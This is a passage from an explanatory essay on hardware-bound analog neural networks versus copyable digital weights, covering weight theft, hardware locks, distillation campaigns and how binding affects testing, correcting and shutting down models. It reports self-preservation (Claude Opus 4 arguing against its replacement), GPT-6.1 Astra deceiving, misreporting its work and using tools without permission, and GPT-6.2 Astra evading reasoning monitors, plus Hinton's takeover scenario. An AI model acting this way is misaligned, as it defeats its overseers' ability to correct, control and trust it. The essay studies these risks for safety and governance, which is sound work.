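Anchors require both networks to process some of the same inputs. The vec2vec method, from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), doesn't. It learns to translate between the vectors that different text-embedding models use to summarise whole texts. Small adapter networks convert each model's vectors into a shared format and back. In one test, the translated vector was closest to the correct text's vector 99% of the time. A standard geometric matching method also produced vectors that pointed in roughly the right direction, but it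 almost never picked out the right text. These models all summarise text for similar purposes, so the result may not extend to networks that have learned very different things.

Recent work has moved on to language models' key-value caches, the intermediate results a model stores as it reads a text. According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), copies of the same model can share these caches directly, but different models generally need a translation. Related models can transfer caches directly only if the caches have the same shape. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) therefore uses pairs such as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which both have 36 layers and store the same amount of data per layer.

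Learned translations can handle caches of different shapes, but they are harder to build and maintain. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) uses multi-layer networks because the relationship between two models' caches may be far from linear. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) notes that building a separate translator for each pair takes more work as the number of models grows. A thousand machines would need 999,000 one-way translators, or 2,000 if each machine had one translator into a shared format and one out of it. Translators may also go out of date quickly. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) examined seven families of open models and found that, within a year, the newest models in every family except Meta's had moved away from the standard cache format. *LatentPort* (2026) reports that,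 with one of the newer formats, a model with 9 billion weights continued from the memory of one with 4 billion without rereading the text.

However well these translations work, they pool learning only if the receiving model trains on the translated signals, as a student trains on a teacher's answers. A model trained in medicine could read a patient's file and pass its cache to a general model, which might then answer questions about that patient better. But unless the general model trained on the translated cache, its weights would stay the same, and it would need the specialist's help again with the next patient.

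### Replaying stored experience

Machines can also pool the data they learn from. Each one records what its sensors receive, and the others train on the recordings. This avoids losing information through averaging, and nobody has to guess which inputs will reveal what a machine knows.

Training a network on all the data in one place usually gives the best accuracy. Lin and colleagues' network reached 86% on CIFAR-10 this way. With the data divided among 20 machines, their method reached 80.7% after 100 rounds, or 71.4% when the division was very uneven. Li and Wang's networks also usually did slightly better when trained on everyone's data, although in one test the simplest network consistently did better by exchanging answers.

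The main drawback is that every machine has to learn everything itself. A thousand digital copies can each process a thousandth of the data and then share the results, whereas a thousand unlike machines would each have to process all of it. If each machine records a year of experience and can train on recordings at ten times normal speed, it would need a century to learn from the whole group's recordings. Storage is less of a problem, since a thousand machines recording one megabyte per second each would produce about 32 petabytes a year.

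Some owners, such as the hospitals Li and Wang had in mind, can't share their data at all. *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning* proposes that devices jointly train a generator, a model that produces artificial examples resembling everyone's data. Each device can then use it to fill the gaps in its own data, but training the generator may reveal some private information. The generator must also be portable, so analog devices would need digital hardware to run it.

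### What researchers have tried on physical devices

Replaying data is the method closest to existing practice with physical devices. Wright and colleagues trained their laser network on stored recordings of vowels, and a second device could train on the same recordings. The missing step is for several physical devices to gather different data and learn from one another's recordings.

Most research on passing answers to analog hardware involves a digital teacher and one analog student. *Knowledge Distillation Circumvents Nonlinearity for Optical Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses a digital network to train one designed for optics, and reports that distillation works particularly well when the two have similar designs. *Neural Tangent Knowledge Distillation for Optical Convolutional Networks* (2025) also corrects for differences between the simulated and the real optical system. Zhou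 and colleagues simulated their analog student. The experiments on federated distillation, codistillation and translation described above all used digital models. There appear to be no published experiments in which several analog machines pool their answers or translate one another's signals.

Mismatch between devices might even make their pooled answers more useful. Averaging repeated runs of one device leaves its consistent errors in place, but averaging the answers of a hundred different devices would reduce the typical error to a tenth of a single device's if their errors are independent. Errors from their common design would remain, and every device in the group would learn them.

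## What hardware-bound weights would change for copying and theft

The differences between analog devices that stop them from averaging their weights would also make it harder for a thief to use one device's settings on another. By contrast, a thief who copies a digital model's weights can run the model on any suitable computer.

### Stealing a digital model

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 AI and security experts, explains why weights are an attractive target for theft. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To reproduce these models, a rival would need the data, the training methods and similar computing power. A thief with the weights needs only the architecture (how the network's parts fit together) and enough processors to run the model, which costs less than half a cent per thousand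 tokens. Many employees know the architecture, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The developer still has its own copy and may not notice the theft.

RAND lists 38 ways to get at the weights, including stolen passwords, bribery, forgotten backup copies and armed break-ins, and defines five levels of security. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing the second level and moving to the third. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for the highest level. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared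 four ways of getting developers to adopt such measures, from legally binding standards to voluntary cooperation. They expect binding standards to give the most security and burden companies the most.

The size of the weight file helps defenders. If the developer limits outgoing data to one megabit a second, the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model take six months to transfer.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a developer can't lock its training methods in one place as it can its weights, because the methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. These methods are also valuable, because improvements to them halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Binding weights to hardware would not protect the methods, and a rival who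 learned them could train its own device.

### What a thief of analog settings would have

In the two-device example, a thief who copies A's setting into B gets the wrong output. To correct B's output, the thief needs the gains of both devices, the right answers for some inputs, or a record of A's outputs.

The thief of a large device's settings would face the same problem with many more unknowns, but could use the same solutions as the owner. For example, the thief could measure or scan both devices and convert the settings, or steal the owner's digital twin along with the settings and run the model in simulation. The simulation would probably fail with a twin like the one in Wright and colleagues' vowel experiment, where small errors in the twin were enough to ruin the settings. A much more accurate twin would be a good backup for the owner, but together with the settings it would be as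 useful to a thief as a weight file.

The thief could also load the settings into a similar device and train from there. Thompson's evolved circuit recovered quickly after he moved it, and Stanton and colleagues' student networks copied their teacher far better when they started with a rough version of its weights. Stolen settings might save a lot of training even if they didn't work at first.

How well hardware-bound weights protect against theft depends partly on how the owner trains them. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, settings trained to tolerate differences between devices worked far better on other devices than settings fitted closely to one device. An owner who wants to replace broken chips quickly will prefer the tolerant settings, but these are also more useful to a thief. Analog chips that run digitally trained weights offer even less protection, because a thief can steal the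 developer's original file.

A thief might instead take the whole device. The thief would then have one working machine, and the owner would notice the loss. But the owner might have no other copy, so an attacker could destroy the knowledge or hold it to ransom, which is much harder with a file that exists in several places.

Leaks would also matter less, because the leaked settings of an analog device would help only people with similar hardware. Nobody can recall a digital model once people have downloaded it, and RAND counts at least one case in which a model that was among the best of its time leaked irreversibly. The dependence on hardware would also mean that a developer couldn't release an analog model to the public by publishing a file.

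### Soft locks

Digital weights don't have this protection, but engineers can try to add it. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) develops several ways to make a model work properly only on authorised processors. Soft locks make the model slow or inaccurate on other processors, and hard locks make it useless on them.

The soft locks exploit the fact that processors support different kinds of arithmetic. Developers often compress a model by pruning it, which sets some weights to zero, or by quantising it, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Nvidia's H100 has circuits that speed up calculations with many zeros, for example, while Google's TPU v4i doesn't. A soft lock trains the model further so that it works well in one form and badly in another:

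*L* = *L*_authorised + λ (ε − *L*_unauthorised)²

The first term is the ordinary loss of the model in its authorised form. The second term is smallest when the unauthorised form has a loss of ε. Clifford and colleagues set λ to 1 and ε to 5. A loss of 5 is very bad, since with ten classes a model that gives every class the same probability has a loss of only 2.3.

After this training, a ResNet-18 recognised 93% of CIFAR-10 photographs in its authorised form but 10%, the same as guessing, when pruned to an unauthorised level of 25%. A lock based on number formats lowered accuracy from 90% in a 16-bit format to 18% in an 8-bit one. It didn't work between two 8-bit formats, where the training reduced accuracy to 47% even in the authorised format, only six points above the unauthorised one.

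A thief has several ways around a soft lock. Software can imitate arithmetic that a processor doesn't support, which restores the accuracy but takes longer, roughly halving the speed in a test with a language model of 2.7 billion weights. A thief with suitable data can also retrain the model. About five passes through the data undid most of the damage from a lock against 50% pruning, although locks against 5% and 25% pruning were more resistant. Sometimes adding random noise to the weights was enough. Clifford and colleagues tried this because the locked state might occupy only a very small region of possible weights, like a sharp minimum.

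### Hard locks

A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key derived from the hardware itself. The model stays scrambled in storage, and the authorised processor recalculates the key and unscrambles the weights when it loads them. Clifford and colleagues consider three sources for the key, which they call fingerprints:

- **Clock cycles.** The program counts how many cycles a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly. The result has at most 20 bits, so there are about a million possibilities.
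- **Rounding errors.** The program runs a series of matrix calculations and converts the rounding errors into a key. Processors of the same model produce the same key if they run the same software version.
- **Memory patterns.** When a memory chip switches on, tiny manufacturing differences determine whether each cell starts as a 0 or a 1. Engineers call such a pattern a physically unclonable function. It can supply more than 256 bits and identify a single device.

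The third fingerprint uses the same kind of device mismatch that makes analog settings hard to move, but only to supply a key. The weights themselves are ordinary digital ones.

On a small image network, the right fingerprint restored the full accuracy of 95.4%, and a wrong one gave 10%. A thief can try every possible key. With standard encryption, each attempt took 0.3 seconds of processor time, so trying all the possible clock fingerprints would take less than four days. The right key is also easy to spot, because correctly decrypted weights cluster around zero and wrongly decrypted ones are spread evenly. Clifford and colleagues removed this clue by transforming the weights before encrypting them, so that a wrong key also gives plausible weights and the thief has to run the model to check each one. Each attempt then took 1.3 seconds, and trying all the keys would take 16 days. Larger models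 would take longer, but a thief could divide the work among many processors, although trying every key would still be infeasible with 256 bits.

Clifford and colleagues rate the locks as follows:

| Lock | Effect on unauthorised hardware | Cost of breaking it | Overhead for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning level (soft) | Slower or less accurate | Moderate, similar to fine-tuning | Small |
| Number format (soft) | Slower or less accurate | Moderate, similar to fine-tuning | Small |
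| Clock cycles (hard) | No better than guessing | High | Moderate |
| Rounding errors (hard) | No better than guessing | High | Moderate |
| Memory pattern (hard) | No better than guessing | Infeasible | Small |

These ratings assume that the thief has the locked weights but not the authorised hardware. That is a large assumption for the clock and rounding locks, because a thief can buy or rent a processor of the right model. The RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, even has the same clock fingerprint as the professional RTX A6000. The rounding lock could also shut out the owner after a software update.

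The threat model excludes attackers who have physical access to the authorised hardware or can infer secrets from side effects such as its power use. Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security by itself, and that a knowledgeable attacker with the right access could get around them. The locks also don't prevent anyone from copying the model through its outputs.

### Locks have a key, and analog devices don't

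A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, short enough to send in a text message, and anyone who has it can turn the scrambled file into a perfect copy of the model. The authorised processor also has to hold the unscrambled weights in its memory while the model runs, so an attacker who can read that memory doesn't need the key. The developer probably has an unscrambled original somewhere too.

An analog device that learned its own settings has no key and no unlocked original, which would be the easiest targets for a thief. The closest thing to a key is a full description of the device's physical properties, the *d* in the notation for portable knowledge. Those properties may never have been measured, and the description could be larger than the settings if many parts interact.

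The protection is less clearly defined than encryption. A slightly wrong description of an analog device might still produce a usable copy, whereas decrypting with one wrong bit in the key produces nonsense. Cryptographers can estimate how long it would take to guess a key, but no comparable estimate exists for analog devices. Better measuring instruments could also weaken the protection without any change to the device.

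### Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation gets around both kinds of protection because the copier needs only the model's answers. If the student is digital, one successful distillation could turn an analog machine's knowledge into a file that anyone can copy.

RAND included distillation among its 38 attacks in 2024, when most of the experts were very unsure how feasible the attacks specific to AI were. Developers have since reported large-scale distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the US developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of secretly training on answers from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It identified the companies from network addresses, account data and similar evidence. One of them, MiniMax,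 was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had switched nearly half of its traffic to that model.

Later figures are much higher. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic wrote to two US senators about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic named at least seven Chinese companies in a further report in September.

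| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |

There were nearly 190 times as many exchanges attributed to Alibaba as samples DeepSeek used to distil R1, though some of the exchanges may not have been training data. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help with its own AI research.

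Someone who records a model's answers can pass them on to others. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports an allegation that another company, SenseTime, trained on Claude transcripts it had bought from data vendors.

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. Its accusations have some outside support. OpenAI linked an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) describes an alert from the FBI and two other US agencies on 8 September. The agencies named six Chinese companies and said they had been mining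 American models since 2024, including those of OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes in the model's architecture. It said this in July, before Anthropic's September report. When US officials raised distillation that month, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

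### How much such a campaign can reproduce

Distillation of this kind copies selected skills. According to The Straits Times, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Like the student models in DeepSeek's own distillation, the Qwen model had already had its initial training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects later training, while limits on computing power affect the initial training that a new flagship model needs.

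A stolen weight file contains everything the model has learned, including knowledge that the developer trained it not to reveal. A student model trained on the original's outputs may miss whatever the copier didn't think to ask about. It may also lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic argues that this is likely when the distillation is unauthorised, though it reports no tests of this.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American companies. Two people familiar with the developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Sokhansanj argues that policymakers should find out how much it contributes before they impose new restrictions.

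The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites unnamed people who said in November that better safeguards against distillation had slowed Z.AI and Moonshot. Z.AI's next flagship model missed its planned release that month, partly for this reason. If that is right, the companies did depend to some extent on the outputs of American models. But they were also short of computing power, and Z.AI still released a smaller model, so the delays don't show how much they depended on them.

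### Government action

The US government began to respond in April 2026, when the White House told federal agencies in a memorandum to share information about distillation campaigns with AI companies and help them improve their defences, Defense One (2026) reports. The memorandum was a statement of policy and, according to The Next Web, came with no sanctions.

The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, unanimously according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The Center for Data Innovation agrees that existing law has gaps, such as no regular way for the government to share intelligence with targeted companies, but urges policymakers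 to proceed carefully.

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and trade restrictions would be "on the table" for campaigns that amounted to intellectual property theft. The Straits Times notes that distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service, however, restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models.

The strictest measure so far is a Commerce Department rule requiring licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, and the threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Data centres already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, VOA reports. The think tank IAPS had argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that policy on distillation should also deal with access to chips. A copier needs processors to train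 the student model, so the rule could make stolen outputs less useful even if it doesn't stop anyone from collecting them.

### Making outputs harder to learn from

Developers can limit how many questions each account asks, but copiers can spread their questions over many accounts. At its peak, the campaign attributed to Alibaba generated almost three million exchanges a day through some 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A limit might stop that, but could also interrupt customers who run automated programs. Moonshot reportedly sent nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day, which is well within ordinary use.

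Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts that target one skill. It also checks new customers more carefully and shares information with other developers. If only some developers do this well, copiers can go elsewhere. Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use, according to a source cited by The Business Times.

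Another defence is to reveal less. A developer can return only text and withhold the probabilities. In Dubiński and colleagues' main experiment, a student model learned things from the probabilities that it did not learn from the text. A student can still learn whatever the answers openly contain, and customers lose a way to judge how confident the model is. A developer can also hide the model's written reasoning. This removes some of the best training material, since DeepSeek's small models learned to reason from worked solutions, but it makes it harder for users to check how the model reached an answer.

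Developers might also alter the answers so that student models learn less from them. Anthropic says it is working on safeguards of this sort that won't make Claude worse for legitimate customers, but gives no figures for how well they work or how much they worsen answers for users. Making answers less useful for training conflicts to some extent with keeping them useful to customers, because a clear and correct solution helps a student model for much the same reason it helps a person.

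Analog hardware would add one obstacle, the limited rate at which a single machine can answer questions. At one answer per second, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would take one machine almost five years, even if it served nobody else. The 800,000 samples behind DeepSeek's small models would take about nine days. A commercial service would need many machines, though, and a copier could question them all.

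## What hardware-bound knowledge would change for testing, correcting and withdrawing models

Hinton worries less about theft of portable knowledge than about whether people could stop a system that has it. In his 2023 abstract, he concludes that large digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people. They are also immortal. Because they did not evolve, he expects them to be less prone to religion and war than people. But if a digital superintelligence wanted to take control, he thinks it unlikely that anyone could stop it. He therefore thinks the most urgent question in AI research is how to ensure that such systems never want control.

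### What the conclusion needs besides copying

Two facts about digital hardware support this conclusion: a model's weights survive the loss of any one machine, and copies that pool what they learn are more likely to outdo people. But a model could be both immortal and very knowledgeable without being harmful.

The system would also have to pursue control, or something that control would help it achieve. Hinton only says "if", but there is some evidence from tests using fictional scenarios. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 learned that Anthropic would take it offline and replace it. The model argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved in "concerning" ways when the scenario left it no ethical option.

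Copies would then have to run somewhere people couldn't switch them off. A stored file does nothing until someone loads it onto enough processors and powers them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI has admitted that its models escaped from isolated test environments and broke into other organisations' websites and services. A model would be going further if it ran a copy of its own weights outside the company. The blogger thezvi discusses that danger in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety document for a later model, writing that AI agents that do research inside a company may have opportunities to obtain passwords or model weights.

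Finally, people would have to fail to stop the system in time. Hinton expects them to fail because a much smarter system would be very good at manipulating them. MIT Sloan quotes him saying that even if such systems can't pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". He also said they might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, so he accepts that they would depend on people at first.

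Even without copies of itself, a hardware-bound machine much smarter than its owners could manipulate them into keeping it running and building successors for it to teach. Binding knowledge to hardware therefore weakens Hinton's argument but doesn't refute it. Machines that couldn't share weights would probably take longer to become that capable, and they would spread more slowly.

### Seven ways to control a trained model

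Being able to copy a model also helps the people trying to control it. No large hardware-bound model exists, so the entries for bound settings below are either extrapolated from results on small devices and simulations or based on argument alone.

| Control measure | Portable weights | Hardware-bound settings | Basis for the bound case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one copy on behalf of all | Works, apart from rounding differences | Each device needs its own tests | Simulations and small devices |
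| Repeating a test exactly | Possible if the arithmetic is fixed | Noise and drift change the result | Small devices |
| Restoring an earlier version | Load a saved file on any machine | Reload saved settings on the same device, if it still works | Mostly argument |
| Correcting every copy | Send out new weights | Teach or adjust each device | Mostly argument |
| Inspecting internal settings | Read every weight and signal | Measure whatever instruments can reach | Small devices |
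| Shutting a system down for good | Find and delete every copy | Destroy the device and any students it has taught | Argument |
| Recalling a released model | Impossible once people have the file | Collect the devices | Argument |

### Testing

A developer that tests a few digital copies of a model learns about all of them. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held it back after internal tests. Engadget reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessors, misreported what it had done, and used outside tools without permission. Every copy would have had the same weights, so OpenAI could reject them all based on one set of tests.

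A model may behave differently in use than in a test, even with the same weights. Thezvi reports that OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested than it had found with the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. Copying doesn't solve this problem, but it lets testers put identical copies into many situations and compare what they do.

When models are hardware-bound, a good test result on one device is only weak evidence about another. In simulations by Büchel and colleagues, hardware noise made a language model refuse fewer harmful requests, so safety behaviour as well as accuracy can change from device to device.

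A manufacturer could test a sample of its devices. If 1% of all the devices had a dangerous fault, a random sample of 300 would include no faulty ones about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). After 300 clean tests, a manufacturer of 10,000 devices could therefore say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 100 were faulty. To find every faulty device, it would have to test them all. Devices that kept learning after the sale would need further tests.

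Differences between devices could also be an advantage, because identical copies share every fault. A prompt that gets around the safeguards of one digital copy will usually work on all the others, whereas an attacker might have to adapt it to each hardware-bound device. How much protection this would give is unknown, however, and devices that had learned from the same teacher might share many of its weaknesses.

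Engineers can also repeat a digital test exactly if they fix the order of the additions, as Cooper and colleagues did. This helps them find the cause of a fault, as OpenAI plans to do for GPT-6.1 Astra. Engineers can change one word of the input and know that any difference in the output comes from that word. With a noisy analog device, they would have to run both inputs many times and compare the averages.

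The difference is larger when testers are looking for rare faults, which take many questions to find. Suppose they want to ask a million questions, and a machine answers one per second. A thousand digital copies would finish in 17 minutes, while a single hardware-bound device would need almost 12 days and may drift in that time. If the device learns as it works, the test itself will also change it.

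### Restoring and correcting

Developers of digital models save the weights at many stages of training, so a bad result late in training doesn't wipe out the earlier progress. Engadget reports that OpenAI will still use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for future versions of GPT-6. A base model is the network after its long initial training, before the shorter training that shapes how it behaves. OpenAI intends to train it further with reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also says that OpenAI will keep refining the underlying model. Both accounts draw on the same Wall Street Journal report, so neither independently confirms the other.

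Shelving a digital model is therefore very different from destroying it. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as a delay and quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later.

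The new version did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. That resembles one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1. If OpenAI built the new version on the same base model, as it had said it would, then reusing that model preserved its abilities and perhaps some of its problems.

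After a failed correction, engineers could restore a bound device by reloading its saved settings, but they would have to recalibrate it if the hardware had drifted. If device A's gain were still 1.2, its saved setting of 0.5 would again produce an output of 0.6. If the gain had drifted to 1.1, the output would be 0.55. A digital developer can also start ten training runs in parallel from the same saved weights and keep the best, whereas engineers with a single bound device would have to try corrections one at a time and reset it after each.

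Once a digital correction works, the developer sends the new weights to its servers, and every copy there is updated within minutes. Downloaded copies change only if their owners update them. Bound devices would each have to be trained on the correction, and Stanton and colleagues' experiments suggest that students wouldn't copy a corrected teacher perfectly. If the correction failed on 2% of 10,000 devices, 200 would still have the fault, and the manufacturer would have to retest all 10,000 to find them.

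Some corrections don't require changing the weights. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. Developers can restrict a bound device's connections and tools in the same way. They can also run a digital filter on its inputs and outputs, and copy improved versions to every device at once.

### Inspecting a model from inside

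Researchers can read every weight of a digital model and record every signal inside it without changing its behaviour. Understanding what these numbers mean is much harder, but researchers can save the weights and examine them again when they have better methods. Anthropic says it regrets retiring models partly because researchers can still learn a lot from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.

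Engineers can inspect less of an analog device than of a digital model. They can read the conductances in a memristor grid one by one, but in other devices the important properties may be inside a material or in unplanned interactions like those in Thompson's evolved circuit. A probe may also disturb the circuit it measures. Researchers who worked out what one part of a device did would still have to check whether the corresponding part of the next device did the same.

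For now, developers rely heavily on reading models' written reasoning, which would work whether or not a model is tied to one machine. But thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some of OpenAI's tests. If developers can trust the written reasoning less, they will have more need to look inside the model, which would be harder if it were tied to one machine.

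### Shutting a model down

To shut a digital model down permanently, its developer has to delete every copy, including forgotten backups and any stolen copies. Developers also have reasons to keep the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", and cited the value to research, users' attachment to particular models, the risk that models will misbehave to avoid shutdown and, most speculatively, the models' own welfare.

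Storing weights costs little, but offering a model to the public requires processors, and Anthropic says this cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Retirement therefore usually means that a company stops running a model but keeps the file. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot, and to others on request, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Model deprecations*, a guide for software developers, Anthropic says it hopes to make other past models publicly available again at some point.

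If a bound device has never taught another machine, destroying it destroys what it has learned. An owner who had found a dangerous ability could be sure that nobody would restart the system later, but also couldn't undo the decision if it turned out to be a mistake. To preserve a retired model, the owner would have to keep the device in working order and couldn't use it for anything else. Anthropic interviews models before retirement and stores the transcripts with the weights. If a bound device failed, only records like these transcripts would remain.

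A system might also be harder to shut down if the shutdown is permanent. Anthropic hopes that retiring models more gently will give them less cause to resist. A developer can honestly tell a digital model that its weights will survive, but often couldn't say the same to a model bound to its hardware. It is unclear whether such assurances change how models behave. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement, but Anthropic warns that the context can bias such answers.

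### Recalling a model after release

If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can easily withdraw it by switching it off. Once the developer has published the weights, it can remove the file from its website and withdraw the licence, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep using it and pass it on.

Even near-perfect cooperation wouldn't be enough to withdraw a downloaded model. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded it and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that all of them do is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 20,000. On average ten copies remain, and any one of them can be copied and distributed again.

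With 10,000 bound devices and the same cooperation, ten would also remain, but their owners couldn't make more by copying the settings. The recall would cut the number of working machines by 99.9%, and the number would stay that low unless the owners used the remaining machines to train others. This is the clearest advantage of binding, though nobody has built such machines.

Teaching is also the biggest gap in this protection. If anyone trains a digital student on a bound device's answers, the problem of recall returns. Differences in hardware might keep some hidden traits from passing to the student, but a dangerous skill that showed openly in the answers could well pass. Binding would therefore mainly slow the spread, from minutes to months in the earlier example of a thousand machines.

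Those extra months would matter most if other controls had already failed. Until then, developers depend on testing, inspecting and correcting their models, and binding a model to its hardware makes all of these harder. The trade-off would be poor for a system its owners could still improve, but better for one that had begun to spread against their wishes.

### Would developers give up copying to save energy?

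Another LessWrong user, nicky, replied to the post by the gears to ascension, arguing that mortal machines would have no broad use unless they cost several orders of magnitude less than ordinary ones, because being able to duplicate a trained model would otherwise outweigh the savings.

A rough calculation supports this for large language models. In the earlier example, training a model with a trillion weights took about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If a machine then runs the model at 10,000 tokens a second for five years, it processes 1.6 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training therefore takes 38 times as many operations as five years of use. If 10,000 digital machines share one training run, each machine's share is negligible. A bound device that has to learn everything for itself needs about 39 times as many operations in total as one of the digital machines, so it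 would have to use 1/39 as much energy per operation to match that machine's total energy use.

Karfakis and Gupta cite projections of 40- to 140-fold energy savings, which might let a bound device break even or do somewhat better. But those projections are for chips that run ordinary digital weights, which a developer could still copy. The gears to ascension similarly argues, in reply to nicky, that most of the benefit comes from computing where the weights are stored, which doesn't require mortality.

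Bound devices would compare much better with digital machines if they started from shared settings and needed only 1% of the full training. The total would then be about 1.4 times that of a digital machine, and more efficient hardware could easily offset the difference. But nearly all of the knowledge would then be portable, so most of the risks of copying would remain.

Developers could also no longer change models quickly. When Anthropic retires a model, the same processors can run its successor. A company whose models were tied to their hardware would have to retrain or replace every device for each new release. OpenAI and Anthropic currently compete to release better models every few months.

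The balance could be different for small devices that learn mainly from their own surroundings, such as a sensor that adapts to one machine or a prosthetic hand that adapts to its wearer. Their training is short, battery life matters, and what one learns may be of little use to another. Hinton's conclusion is also least worrying for these devices.

A developer that adopted bound hardware for large systems to make them safer would bear the disadvantages itself, while the benefit of easier recall would go mostly to other people. Rivals with digital hardware would continue to pool what their copies learned. Governments could require binding for the most dangerous systems, but regulators would then have to inspect every device separately. Bound hardware could also increase the risks if it were as efficient as its supporters hope. The gears to ascension warns that low-power machines might overtake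 the brain in intelligence per watt sooner than digital ones. Electricity would then be less of a limit on how many such machines people could run.
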